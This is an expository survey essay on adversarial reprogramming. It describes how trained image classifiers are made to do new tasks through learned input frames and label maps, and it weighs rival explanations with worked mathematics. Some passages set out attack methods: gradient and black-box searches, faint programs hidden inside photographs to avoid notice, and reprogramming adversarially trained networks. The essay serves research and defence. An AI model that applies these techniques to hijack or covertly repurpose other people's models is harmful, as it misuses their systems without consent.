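# Adversarial Reprogramming and the Type of Input a Network Takes

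## What it means to reprogram a network, and what an input space is

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network perform a task it was never trained for, without changing the network. The person doing it controls only the network's input and how to interpret its output. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the technique by making image classifiers count squares and recognize handwritten digits. Researchers still disagree about why it works. Much of the disagreement concerns the kind of input a network takes, because one can slightly adjust the numbers that make up an image but can only replace the words in a sentence with other words.

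### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many constants, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a classifier as a function that takes a list of real numbers and returns one number between 0 and 1 for each class, with the numbers adding up to 1. The class with the largest number is the label. Many classifiers in this literature are trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, Inception V3, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total, and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class.

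A network's loss is a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each adjustable number rises slightly. To train the network, a computer calculates the gradient with respect to the weights, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same calculation works with the weights fixed and the input free to vary. The gradient then shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would make a chosen label more likely.

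An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The alteration is usually small by some measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner list three such measures: the number of pixels that differ, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single value. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that one gradient step is often enough to produce an adversarial example. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They attribute its success to many small changes adding up. A weighted sum over n inputs, with weights of average size w, shifts by εwn if every input moves by ε in the worst direction. For an input the size of Inception V3's and an ε of one 255th of the brightness range, the shift is about 1,050w, roughly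 a thousand times the effect of changing one pixel value of average weight from black to white.

To compute a gradient, the attacker needs the network's weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers, and must estimate by trial which changes help. This kind of search is usually called *zeroth-order* optimisation, and *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes it as the common method for reprogramming closed models.

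An ordinary adversarial example works for one image, and the next image needs a new calculation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a universal perturbation, which they defined as one fixed pattern, no larger than a set limit, that changes the label of at least a chosen share of natural images when added to them. To find one, they went through 10,000 images, calculated the smallest extra change that would give each one a different label, added that change to the pattern, and shrank the pattern whenever it exceeded the limit. On images not used in the search, a pattern that moved no value by more than 10 levels out of 255 changed the label in 78 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the network.

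That is close to reprogramming, but the two differ greatly in what counts as success. Any wrong label counted there, so it didn't matter that the network assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant" labels. A pattern that makes a network do a new task has to keep the inputs distinguishable so that each gets the correct answer.

### A classifier that counts squares

Reprogramming chains three functions. The source network f is a trained network reused with its weights unchanged, and the new task is called the target task. An input map g turns each target-task input x into something f accepts, and a label map h converts f's output into an answer to the target task. The reprogrammed system is h(f(g(x))), and the aim is for it to match the correct answer on as many inputs as possible. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) and *On the Learnability of Model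 Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) both state the problem in this form.

Elsayed and colleagues illustrated reprogramming with a target task of counting squares. Each input for this task was a 36-by-36-pixel image containing one to ten white squares with black frames, placed at random among 16 possible positions. The source networks were ImageNet classifiers, including Inception V3.

The input map put the small picture in the middle of a 299-by-299 image and filled the rest with a coloured frame. The frame is the program, a set of learned numbers that is the same for every picture. For Inception V3, it has 264,315 values. A tanh function keeps each value between −1 and 1, the range of the rescaled images the network was trained on.

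The experimenters fixed the label map in advance. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The labels deliberately had no connection to the numbers they stood for.

Elsayed and colleagues trained only the frame. They gave the source network framed pictures whose counts they knew, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the frame, adjusted the frame, and repeated this for up to 100,000 steps. A small penalty on large values discouraged the frame from fitting the training pictures too closely. After training, the attacker only had to put the frame around a new picture, submit it to the source network, and look up the resulting label in the list.

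A frame is one of several designs. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* distinguishes padding, which surrounds the picture as here, from overlays, which add the learned pattern to the picture itself. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) describes reprogramming as placing two extra layers around a frozen model, and adds the condition that the target task should be simpler than the source task, with smaller inputs and fewer classes. Counting squares meets this condition because it has 3,888 input values and ten classes, compared with 268,203 and a thousand for the source task.

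### Continuous, discrete and mixed input

A network's input space is the set of all inputs it accepts, together with any measure of distance between them. Continuous input consists of numbers that can be changed by small amounts. Discrete input consists of symbols from a finite list, such as the words of a language or the four bases of DNA, with nothing in between. Mixed input, such as a photograph with a written question about it, has parts of both kinds.

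Text models take tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that only identifies it. Tokens 4,051 and 4,052 may be unrelated, so adding 1 to a token's number has no useful meaning. We can still measure the distance between two sentences, for instance by counting the positions at which they differ, but the smallest possible change is to a whole token.

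A text model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of real numbers from a table. There is a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a small step along it generally leads to a vector that matches no token. Relaxation works around this by searching over weighted mixtures of tokens, though the result must then be converted back to actual tokens. Someone with white-box access could also skip the tokens and feed in vectors directly. The input space therefore depends on where a person can supply input to the system as well as on the kind of data.

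Stored images complicate the contrast because they are discrete too. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), an ordinary greyscale image allows 256 values per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, so a pixel cannot have a brightness of 100.4. A colour image has three such values per pixel, which gives about 16 million colours. Carlini and Wagner treat each value as a real number at first, optimise the values using the gradient, and then round them to the nearest whole level.

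Carlini and Wagner report that rounding pixel values slightly reduces the quality of their adversarial images, but that they could always repair the loss by adjusting one value at a time. They even made Inception V3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each value, the smallest change an image file can hold. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) surveyed 35 attack methods and found that almost all produce real-valued images, some of which stop fooling the classifier once converted to valid image files. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because rounding matters when the whole alteration is about the size of one level but hardly matters, as Carlini and Wagner note, when an attack moves values by a tenth of their range. Rounding has little effect on a program of the kind Elsayed and colleagues used, since the program may use the entire range and rounding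 shifts each value by at most half a level, about 0.2 percent of that range.

For images, "continuous" means a grid fine enough for gradients to guide the search. The levels are in order, neighbouring levels have nearly the same effect, and a gradient at level 100 is a good guide to what happens at 101. Carlini and Wagner found something similar over longer distances. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the network's raw score for the chosen class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A vocabulary has no such order, and only experiments on text can show whether this stops reprogramming or just makes the search harder.

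### Why the input map must be limited

Elsayed and colleagues allowed in principle that the input map could be any consistent transformation. Taken literally, this makes reprogramming trivial. Suppose an attacker has an ordinary routine that counts squares. The attacker stores ten photographs, one for each of the first ten ImageNet labels, and checks that the source network labels them correctly. When a picture with three squares arrives, the routine counts them and the attacker submits the stored photograph of a white shark. The network returns "white shark", which the label map converts to "three". The combined system is as accurate as the routine, which does all the counting.

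Let s(x) be the attacker's own answer for x, and let a_k be a stored picture whose label the label map h sends to k. If the input map is g(x) = a_{s(x)}, then h(f(g(x))) = s(x) for every x. The only requirement on f is that it give ten different outputs for some ten inputs. The construction therefore works even for an untrained network with random weights, if the attacker can find such inputs, and it works equally well with stored sentences or stored photographs. A claim that some network "can be reprogrammed" for any task is therefore uninformative unless it specifies what the input map may do.

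Englert and Lazić supply the missing condition when they describe the original maps as "simple and computationally inexpensive". Later work has loosened this condition. According to *Generalizing to Out-of-Sample Degradations via Model Reprogramming* (2024), results with padding depend on how much room there is to pad, so some researchers have replaced the padding with a trainable encoder, which is a small network. An encoder can learn part or all of the target task, and the more of it the encoder learns, the more the stored-picture problem returns.

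How much an input map does depends more on the computation it performs on each x than on how many learned parameters it has. The frame for Inception V3 has over a quarter of a million learned parameters, but it is the same for every picture, so the source network has to combine the picture and the program. An encoder with a tenth as many parameters could combine them before the network receives anything.

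Ye and colleagues fix which input maps and label maps are allowed. For learned patterns added to the input, they prove that, under conditions on the source network, the number of target examples that suffices grows with the number of learned values plus a measure of the label map's complexity. A richer map can lower the best achievable error but require more data to reach it. Their analysis covers total error and does not separate out the source network's contribution, so an encoder that solved the task by itself would count as a complete success. The label map needs a limit for the same reason, since a large trained model reading all thousand outputs could do the classification itself.

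### Three comparisons that test a claim of reprogramming

High accuracy has several possible sources, then, and one can test for each by taking something away.

One way to test whether the source network contributes anything is to remove it, put a simple classifier directly on top of the program, and train that classifier on the target task. If the result is as accurate as the reprogrammed network, the accuracy is no evidence that the network contributed anything. Elsayed and colleagues point out that in a purely linear model an added program can only shift the scores by a constant, so a linear classifier does no better with a frame than on the bare pictures. Counting squares on a grid is a linear task. One suitable pixel at each of the 16 positions shows whether a square is there, and adding up those pixels gives the count s. If the score for answer k is ks − k²/2, the correct count always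 gets the highest score. The accuracy of over 97 percent that Elsayed and colleagues report on all six networks therefore shows that a program can get a photograph classifier to count, but leaves open whether the network contributed any ability that a linear classifier lacks.

The next test applies the same kind of program to an untrained network of the same design. The experimenter learns the program's values afresh, since there is no reason to expect a frame fitted to one set of weights to suit another. Ye and colleagues ran a small version of this test. Their source networks were two classifiers of upright handwritten digits that output only the predicted digit, and the target task was to tell odd from even for digits lying on their side. The input map could use any of four rotations, and the label map could assign each of the ten digits to either odd or even. With 50 examples, the error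 was already below 1 percent on both networks. Without the rotation, it stayed at 35 to 40 percent however many examples they added. On untrained networks, with all rotations and label assignments available, the error was 44 percent in one case and 51 percent in the other, close to guessing.

Training clearly mattered there, but the case was favourable. The target task was one quarter-turn from the source task, and the wrapper had only 4,096 settings in total, whereas an image frame has hundreds of thousands of freely adjustable values. An untrained network may also do badly for an uninteresting reason, such as poorly scaled random weights, as Elsayed and colleagues suggest about their own failures. A fair comparison needs an untrained network that passes signals through properly.

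The remaining comparison is with a small model trained from scratch on the target task, using the same examples and about as many learned parameters as the program has. If the small model does equally well, the source network may still be contributing, but only something that would have been easy to get elsewhere. Elsayed and colleagues briefly make a similar comparison, noting that their reprogrammed networks classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, about as well as one would expect from typical fully connected networks, which have a very simple design.

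### The rival explanations

One view is that control of the input is enough, because a deep nonlinear network is capable of so many behaviours that anyone free to set most of its input can find a useful one. Another is that the program reuses features the network learned in training, namely its detectors for edges, textures and shapes. A third is that the architecture is enough, and reprogramming would work even with random weights.

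These views differ on whether untrained networks can be reprogrammed well. Elsayed and colleagues mostly got poor results with them, while Englert and Lazić got good ones after setting up the normalisation layers differently. The views also differ on whether reprogramming should work less well when the target data look nothing like the source network's training data, as the learned-features view suggests. Discrete input is a third point of disagreement. If reprogramming depends on control over the input, it should be weaker with a handful of tokens, which offer far less control than a frame of 264,315 adjustable values. If it depends on learned features, a few well-chosen words might be enough.

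## The view that control of the input is enough: programs added to images

The work that Elsayed and colleagues posted in 2018 and presented in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is still the best case for the view that control of the input is enough. They compare reprogramming to two older tricks from computer security. In a "weird machine", crafted input makes a computer run code that its owner never installed. In "parasitic computing", an attacker exploits network protocols to make other people's machines do a calculation. They note that the comparison is limited, because someone who reprograms a classifier can use it but gains no access to the computer it runs on.

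"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" cites theoretical work by Raghu and colleagues as a reason to expect that a network can be repurposed through its input alone. They studied how many different output patterns a network can produce as its input moves along a single line, and found that this number can grow exponentially with the number of layers, depending on the network's settings. But a large number of patterns doesn't guarantee that a useful one is among them or that a search would find it, so the case rests on the experiments.

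### The program and its training

Let X̃ be a full-sized image with the small picture in its centre and zeros everywhere else. W is an array of learned numbers of the same size, and M is a mask that equals 0 where the picture sits and 1 elsewhere. The program and the image that the attacker submits are

P = tanh(W ⊙ M) and X_adv = X̃ + P,

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Because tanh(0) = 0, the program is exactly zero in the centre and the picture passes through unchanged. The formula is a sum, but with this mask the program and the picture never share a pixel. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the effect easier to see, and note that the method doesn't need it. The same formula reappears in later black-box work, according to *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*.

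For a picture whose correct answer is y, let h(y) be the ImageNet label that stands for y. Training looks for the W that minimises

−log p(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²,

averaged over the training pictures. The first term is small when the network gives the assigned label a high probability. If ten squares should produce "ostrich" and the network gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.9, the term is about 0.1, and at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The second term is the penalty on large values: the sum of the squares of all the learned numbers, multiplied by a constant λ of 0.01 or 0.05.

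Training the program takes nearly all the computation. To make Inception V3 classify CIFAR-10 photographs, Elsayed and colleagues ran 300,000 steps of 300 images each, or 90 million forward and backward passes through the network. Each use of the finished program takes only one query.

### Why the source network has to be nonlinear

The limit on linear models, in which each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, follows from a short calculation by Elsayed and colleagues. Join the picture x and the program θ into one long list, and split the weights in the same way into v_x and v_θ. The score is then

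v_x·x + v_θ·θ.

The second part is the same number for every picture, and no program can change v_x, the weights that determine how the score differs between pictures. If brightening a pixel in the top left corner raised the score by 2 before a program was added, it still raises the score by 2 under any program.

One nonlinear unit is enough to remove this limit. A ReLU, the most common kind, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, the unit max(0, x + θ) takes a pixel x between −1 and 1 and a program value θ, with the weight on x frozen at 1. With θ = 1, the output is x + 1, which rises with the pixel. With θ = −1, the sum is never positive, so the output is zero and the pixel has no effect. Changing the program can therefore switch the pixel's influence on or off without changing the weight.

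Adding the output of a second unit, max(0, −x + θ′), with its own program value θ′, gives the program more control. Setting θ = 1 and θ′ = −1 gives x + 1, the reverse setting gives 1 − x, and setting both to zero gives |x|. The program can therefore make the network respond most strongly to bright pixels, dark pixels or extreme ones without changing its weights. But a program can only choose among weights that already exist, and a unit with a weight of zero on x will not respond to x under any program. Even on the view that control of the input is enough, the network must already have a good supply of units for the program to switch.

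The program enters a real image classifier in a very restricted way. A unit in the first layer computes w·(X̃ + P) + b, which equals w·X̃ + (w·P + b). Training a program therefore amounts to choosing new constants for the first layer, as Elsayed and colleagues observe, and changes none of the weights. With the masked frame, a first-layer unit that covers only the middle of the picture receives nothing from the program. The program and the picture can interact only at the picture's edge and in deeper layers, whose units cover wider areas of the image.

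The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) gives a related explanation, calling the sensitivity that makes adversarial examples possible the "enabler of neural network reprogrammability". Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because a weighted sum over hundreds of thousands of pixels is extremely sensitive, which the fast gradient sign method exploits, but no program can give it a new task. The program has to change how the network responds to the picture, and sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee that.

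### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each network and each task. The tasks were counting squares, classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, and classifying images from CIFAR-10. They also used a version of MNIST with the pixels rearranged. The accuracies below, in percent, are for images not used in training.

| Source network | Counting | MNIST | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
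|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 |

The digits are better evidence than the squares, because a linear classifier can count the squares but gets only about nine in ten digits right when trained directly on MNIST. All six reprogrammed networks beat that, although a small nonlinear network trained from scratch would do at least as well as they did. Memorising the training digits doesn't seem to explain the results, though it was possible because the frame around a digit has about 266,000 learned values and MNIST has only 60,000 training digits. Inception V3 scored 97.8 percent on the training digits, hardly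 more than on new ones.

The reprogrammed networks did much less well on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 59 to 69 percent. Chance is 10 percent, so the frame clearly worked, but these accuracies are poor for networks that classify ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes with 76 to 80 percent accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether no better program exists or their search failed to find one.

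Shuffling the digits' pixels tested the rival view that reprogramming works because the new pictures resemble those the network was trained on. It destroys the strokes and curves and leaves what looks like random speckle. If the networks had been recognising digits by shapes learned from photographs, accuracy should have dropped, but it didn't, and four of the six networks did slightly better on the shuffled digits. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that knowledge transferred from photographs to digits does not explain reprogramming.

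I would put the conclusion more narrowly.

The test shows that the networks did not need strokes or curves, but a fixed rearrangement removes no information. The pixels keep their values and are rearranged the same way in every digit, so a linear classifier would score as well on the shuffled digits as on the originals. The test also does not rule out that training helped in a more general way. Detectors for edges and textures respond to speckle too, and most of the untrained networks in the same study did badly. CIFAR-10 would have been a harder test because the arrangement of the pixels matters more there, but only MNIST was shuffled.

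### Small, faint and hidden programs

A coloured frame that fills 99 percent of the image is easy to spot, so Elsayed and colleagues tried to make the program less visible, using Inception V3 and MNIST. In one experiment they cut the number of program pixels, and in another they limited every program value to a small percentage of the brightness range. Both kinds of program still worked, although the faint ones were nearly invisible and accuracy was lower when the program was very small.

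Their last version hides the digit as well. One fixed rearrangement scatters the digit's pixels, and the program fills the positions left over. A small factor α then shrinks digit and program together, and the result goes on top of an ordinary photograph:

X_adv = clip(X_photo + α tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))),

where "clip" cuts off any value outside the valid range. The submitted image looks like the photograph, and the network still reads the digit, though less accurately than before.

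Every digit was hidden in the same photograph, so the photograph acted as a constant part of the program, and training could adapt W to it. Hiding each digit in a different photograph would be harder. It would also be more realistic for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, since anyone who compared two submissions with the same photograph would see the repetition. Rounding also becomes a problem again when the program is faint. If α limits the changes to 2 percent of the range, every change lies within about five brightness levels, and rounding by half a level is no longer negligible.

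### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training data, with their correct labels, so that the network learns to resist them. Elsayed and colleagues took an Inception V3 trained this way and reprogrammed it to classify MNIST digits. Its accuracy was 97.52 percent, against 97.53 percent for the reprogrammed ordinary version. They suggest that the defence fails because it prepares the network for small changes to photographs, while a program can be large and is combined with unfamiliar data.

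The comparison was slightly uneven, because the program for the resistant network had a weaker penalty and was trained for 100,000 steps instead of 60,000. The defence may also have been mild, since it lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.4 percentage points, and strongly resistant networks usually lose more.

Results differ on harder tasks. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks as the basis for the same kind of program. With a ResNet-18 and a random, fixed label map, accuracy on German traffic signs was 47.1 percent for the ordinary network and 12.4 percent for the adversarially trained one. Matching the labels to the network's own predictions after each round of training raised these figures to 52.9 and 17.5 percent, but the gap stayed about the same. Part of the gap may exist because adversarially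 trained networks are worse classifiers in general. Li and colleagues also saw only noise in the programs for ordinary networks, but shapes, textures and recognisable objects in those for adversarially trained networks. Perhaps programs normally work through patterns that mean nothing to people, and work much less well on a network that has learned to ignore such patterns.

### The prediction about text and other data

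Elsayed and colleagues suggested trying audio, video and text next, and took the success with shuffled digits as a sign that reprogramming across domains was likely. They were most interested in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep an internal state, because some of these can in principle carry out any computation. They conjectured, but did not test, that an attacker could make such a network run any program. The attacker would need inputs that make the network add one to a counter, subtract one, and move its attention when the counter reaches zero, and could then chain these steps together.

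The sum X̃ + P has no direct meaning for tokens, because their numbers only identify them, and there is no range of values for tanh to limit them to. An attacker can still put fixed words before and after a text, much as the image program occupies separate pixels around the picture. But those words can't be found in the same way. For images, the gradient is used to make small changes to hundreds of thousands of values at once, over tens of thousands of steps, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. Attacks on text classifiers therefore needed a different input map or a different search.

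### What visual reprogramming reaches today

Most later work on images treats reprogramming as a way to reuse a network with little computation. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison because it varies the layout, the label map and the training of the program. The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The first two rows are earlier results collected in the paper. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and the average covers 12 datasets.

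| Picture | Program | Label map | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Traffic signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | Trained | Random, fixed | 63.0 | 73.5 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Original size | Trained | Linear, learned | 72.1 | 82.1 | 63.1 | 56.3 |
| Original size | Untrained | Linear, calculated | 60.7 | 50.8 | 47.2 | 54.7 |
| Enlarged | Untrained | Linear, calculated | 86.2 | 72.3 | 79.0 | 68.6 |
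| Enlarged | Trained briefly | Linear, calculated | 86.2 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 69.3 |

The first row is essentially the 2018 method, and its 63.0 percent on CIFAR-10 is within the range that Elsayed and colleagues reported. The later gains come largely from parts of the system other than the program. To calculate a label map, Li, Ansari and colleagues send each training picture through the network once and record the 1,000 raw scores. They use each class's average scores and the variation within classes to calculate a linear rule that assigns new pictures to classes. They don't train the program, yet their average accuracy is twice that of the first row.

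Enlarging the picture helps even more on CIFAR-10. At its original size, a CIFAR-10 picture covers 2 percent of the 224-by-224 image and leaves room for 147,456 program values. Enlarged to 192 by 192, it covers 73 percent and leaves room for 39,936. Accuracy rises from 60.7 to 86.2 percent without training, and from 66.9 to 86.2 with it. Accuracy improves even though the program loses nearly three quarters of its values, which suggests that control of the input is not what matters most. Enlarging presumably helps because the picture then looks more like the photographs that the network learned from.

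Programs still improve accuracy substantially on house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs, which look least like those photographs. Training a pattern that covers the whole picture, instead of surrounding it, raises accuracy from 60.6 to 84.7 percent on SVHN and from 75.9 to 84.5 percent on traffic signs. The SVHN result in the first row is also a fair success for the program, since a random label map doesn't help it.

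How far an input map can make up for a poor label map depends on how freely it can change the input. In the test with digits lying on their side, Ye and colleagues also tried a label map that could only split the ten digits at a single threshold. With 3,200 examples, the error stayed at 34 to 36 percent, even though the input map could still turn the digits upright. A choice of four rotations could not compensate for the wrong label map, whereas the 2018 frames worked even with labels unrelated to the task.

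The highest current figures come from larger networks. A ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures reaches 95.3 percent on CIFAR-10 with the calculated label map and no trained program. For CLIP, a pair of networks that scores how well an image matches a written description, *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 82.7 percent on 11 tasks with only 16 training pictures per class. The paper also proves that if the pattern added to the image is fixed and the weights that combine the descriptions don't depend on the image, everything after CLIP's image network reduces to a single linear map. Such a system is a frozen network with a linear classifier on top, a standard way of reusing trained features. In the 16-picture tests of Li, Ansari and colleagues, 20 rounds of training the input pattern changed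 accuracy, averaged over four versions of CLIP, from 77.2 to 77.0 percent.

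## The rival explanations: learned features or architecture

Enlarging a picture raised accuracy even though it shrank the program, so the source network must itself contribute something. That contribution could come from the network's learned features or from its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. An untrained network can help show which, because it has the architecture but none of the learned features.

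### The case for learned features

Elsayed and colleagues gave their six ImageNet architectures random weights and trained a new MNIST program for each. Inception V3 reached 45.4 percent accuracy on new digits, Inception V4 18.6, ResNet V2 101 17.6, Inception-ResNet V2 11.4 and ResNet V2 152 10.3. The last two figures are about what guessing would give. With trained weights, the same five networks had all scored above 95 percent. The programs for the random networks also looked different from those for the trained networks, and Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming.

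The sixth network, ResNet V2 50, doesn't fit that conclusion. It reached 93.3 percent with random weights and 95.0 percent with trained ones, so training isn't strictly necessary. The failure of the other five surprised Elsayed and colleagues, because theoretical work had shown that very wide networks can perform tasks without any training of their intermediate weights. They suspected badly scaled weights but, as with CIFAR-10, could not tell whether the search had caused the failures.

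A different failure counts against the learned-features view, at least in its simplest form. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried to reprogram CWNet, a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits, to classify MNIST digits. They expected this to be easy because both tasks involve recognising handwritten digits, but it failed however they tuned the training. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, could do the task with a suitable program. Similarity between the tasks was clearly not enough for reprogramming to work, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because CWNet's small size may explain the failure.

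### Gradient alignment

Zheng and colleagues looked for the explanation in the gradients. Let δ be the program, with every value between −1 and 1, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss for picture i with respect to the program's values. For a small program, the average loss over n pictures is approximately

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g,

where g is the average of the g_i. The best δ under this approximation sets every value to −1 or 1, opposite in sign to the matching entry of g. The loss then falls by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. This is the arithmetic of the fast gradient sign method, applied to many pictures at once. On this account, reprogramming works well when the program has many values and when the gradients of different pictures don't cancel.

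Zheng and colleagues measure the cancellation with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁).

The value of r ranges from 0 to 1. For example, suppose there are two pictures and a program with three values, and the gradients are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), whose absolute values add up to 1. The absolute values in each separate gradient also add up to 1, so r = 1, and the program (−1, 0, −1) lowers both losses by 1. If the gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) instead, the average is zero and r = 0. Any small change that lowers the loss on one picture then raises the loss on the other by the same amount.

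The name is a little misleading, because the two gradients in the successful example are at right angles. Zheng and colleagues state that right angles are sufficient for r = 1, but this is not true in general. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, but their average is (1, 0) and r is only ½. In the original example, r = 1 because each gradient is zero wherever the other is not. A large input doesn't guarantee high alignment either. If the entries of n gradients are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, r is about 1/√n regardless of the number of pixels, so it is about 0.1 for 100 pictures.

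The measure does give the right answer for a linear classifier with two equally common classes. Its gradients all point one way for one class and the opposite way for the other, so they largely cancel.

The term L(0) is the loss before any program is added. It is low if the unaltered target pictures already tend to get their assigned labels. Zheng and colleagues found that this term played no significant role across fourteen tasks, which involved three networks and four datasets. This is further evidence against a simple explanation based on task similarity, but it is not very strong, because an arbitrary label map makes L(0) high in almost every case.

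Zheng and colleagues report that alignment and program size correlated with success. Englert and Lazić object that alignment correlated significantly with the final accuracy only when it was measured after reprogramming, not before. They call that correlation unsurprising and of unclear use for prediction. The objection is serious because the measure is meant to identify a suitable source network before anyone trains a program. The earlier measurement might fail because a typical program moves far from δ = 0, where the approximation holds. It crosses the whole brightness range over tens of thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way.

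### Theory based on a linearised network

A newer theory, from *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025), also uses a linear approximation. It analyses reprogramming with the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool that linearizes a network around a starting point. Ye and colleagues describe the theory's main assumption as "spectral regularity of the linearized source model".

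A small general calculation shows why a spectrum, meaning a set of eigenvalues, should matter. Suppose a network has a single output, and let J_i be the gradient of that output, as opposed to the loss, with respect to the program for picture i. Near the starting point, the output for picture i is

f_i(δ) ≈ f_i(0) + J_i·δ.

Let K be the matrix whose entry in row i and column k is J_i·J_k. Training δ with small gradient steps on the squared error shrinks the error along each eigenvector of K at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero never shrinks.

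In a linear network every J_i is the same, so all entries of K are equal and only one eigenvalue differs from zero. Its eigenvector shifts all the outputs together, which matches the familiar result that a program can only change a linear model's scores by a constant. If two pictures instead have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues equal 1 and the program can set the two outputs independently. The eigenvalues therefore describe how independently a program can control the outputs for different pictures, which is more informative than a single number such as r.

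A random network could also have a favourable spectrum, so this kind of theory doesn't by itself favour learned features over architecture. It has the same weakness as the first-order model when the program is large, because the J_i change as the program moves away from its starting point.

### How a program can use random weights

The strongest theoretical case for architecture is a theorem by Englert and Lazić. They proved that a simple network with random weights can do a simple task almost perfectly, given the right program. The network has one hidden layer of k neurons and takes d input values:

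N(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x).

Each w_j is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1/d. Each a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. A positive output stands for one class and a negative output for the other.

The target task loosely imitates MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. Every coordinate takes one of two values, so the data points are corners of a d-dimensional cube. The two classes are built from a vector φ whose entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d. Positive points start at ρφ and negative points at −ρφ, where ρ sets the size of the cube. The sign of each coordinate then flips with probability ½ − τ. With τ = 0.1, about 40 percent of the signs flip, and the classes can still be told apart only because there are many coordinates.

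A neuron is helpful if a_j and w_j·φ have the same sign. Such a neuron raises the output for the positive class or lowers it for the negative class. In a random network, about half the neurons are unhelpful, and they roughly cancel the effect of the helpful ones.

The program p can silence the unhelpful neurons. It adds a constant bias, w_j·p, to the input of each neuron j, as it would in any first layer. Englert and Lazić choose p so that this bias is 0 for every helpful neuron and −√(d/m) for every unhelpful one, where m is the number of unhelpful neurons. To find such a p, they must solve k equations, one per neuron, in d unknowns, one per input dimension. A solution exists if the network is no wider than its input (k ≤ d), because random weights make the equations independent.

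As an example, let d = 4 and φ = (½, ½, ½, ½), and let e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The output weights are +1 and −1 for simplicity. Neurons 3 and 4 are unhelpful, so each needs a bias of −√(4/2) = −√2, which the program p = (0, 0, −√2, √2) provides. The table gives each neuron's value before multiplication by its output weight.

| Neuron | Weights | Output weight | φ, no program | −φ, no program | φ, with program | −φ, with program |
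|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁ | +1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | −e₂ | −1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 3 | e₃ | −1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −e₄ | +1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Network output | | | 0 | 0 | +½ | −½ |

Without the program, the network outputs 0 for both classes, so it can't distinguish them. Adding the program gives the outputs the right signs without changing any weights.

A network with only four neurons handles flipped signs badly, because the program has switched off everything that depended on the third and fourth coordinates. In a large network the errors average out, and the helpful neurons together approximately compute a constant multiple of φ·x. For example, suppose d = 784, as in an MNIST digit, and k = 100. If the input has length 28, the square root of 784, each w_j·x behaves like a random number with standard deviation 1. About 50 neurons are unhelpful, and the program lowers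 the input of each by √(784/50), or about 4, so they almost never become active.

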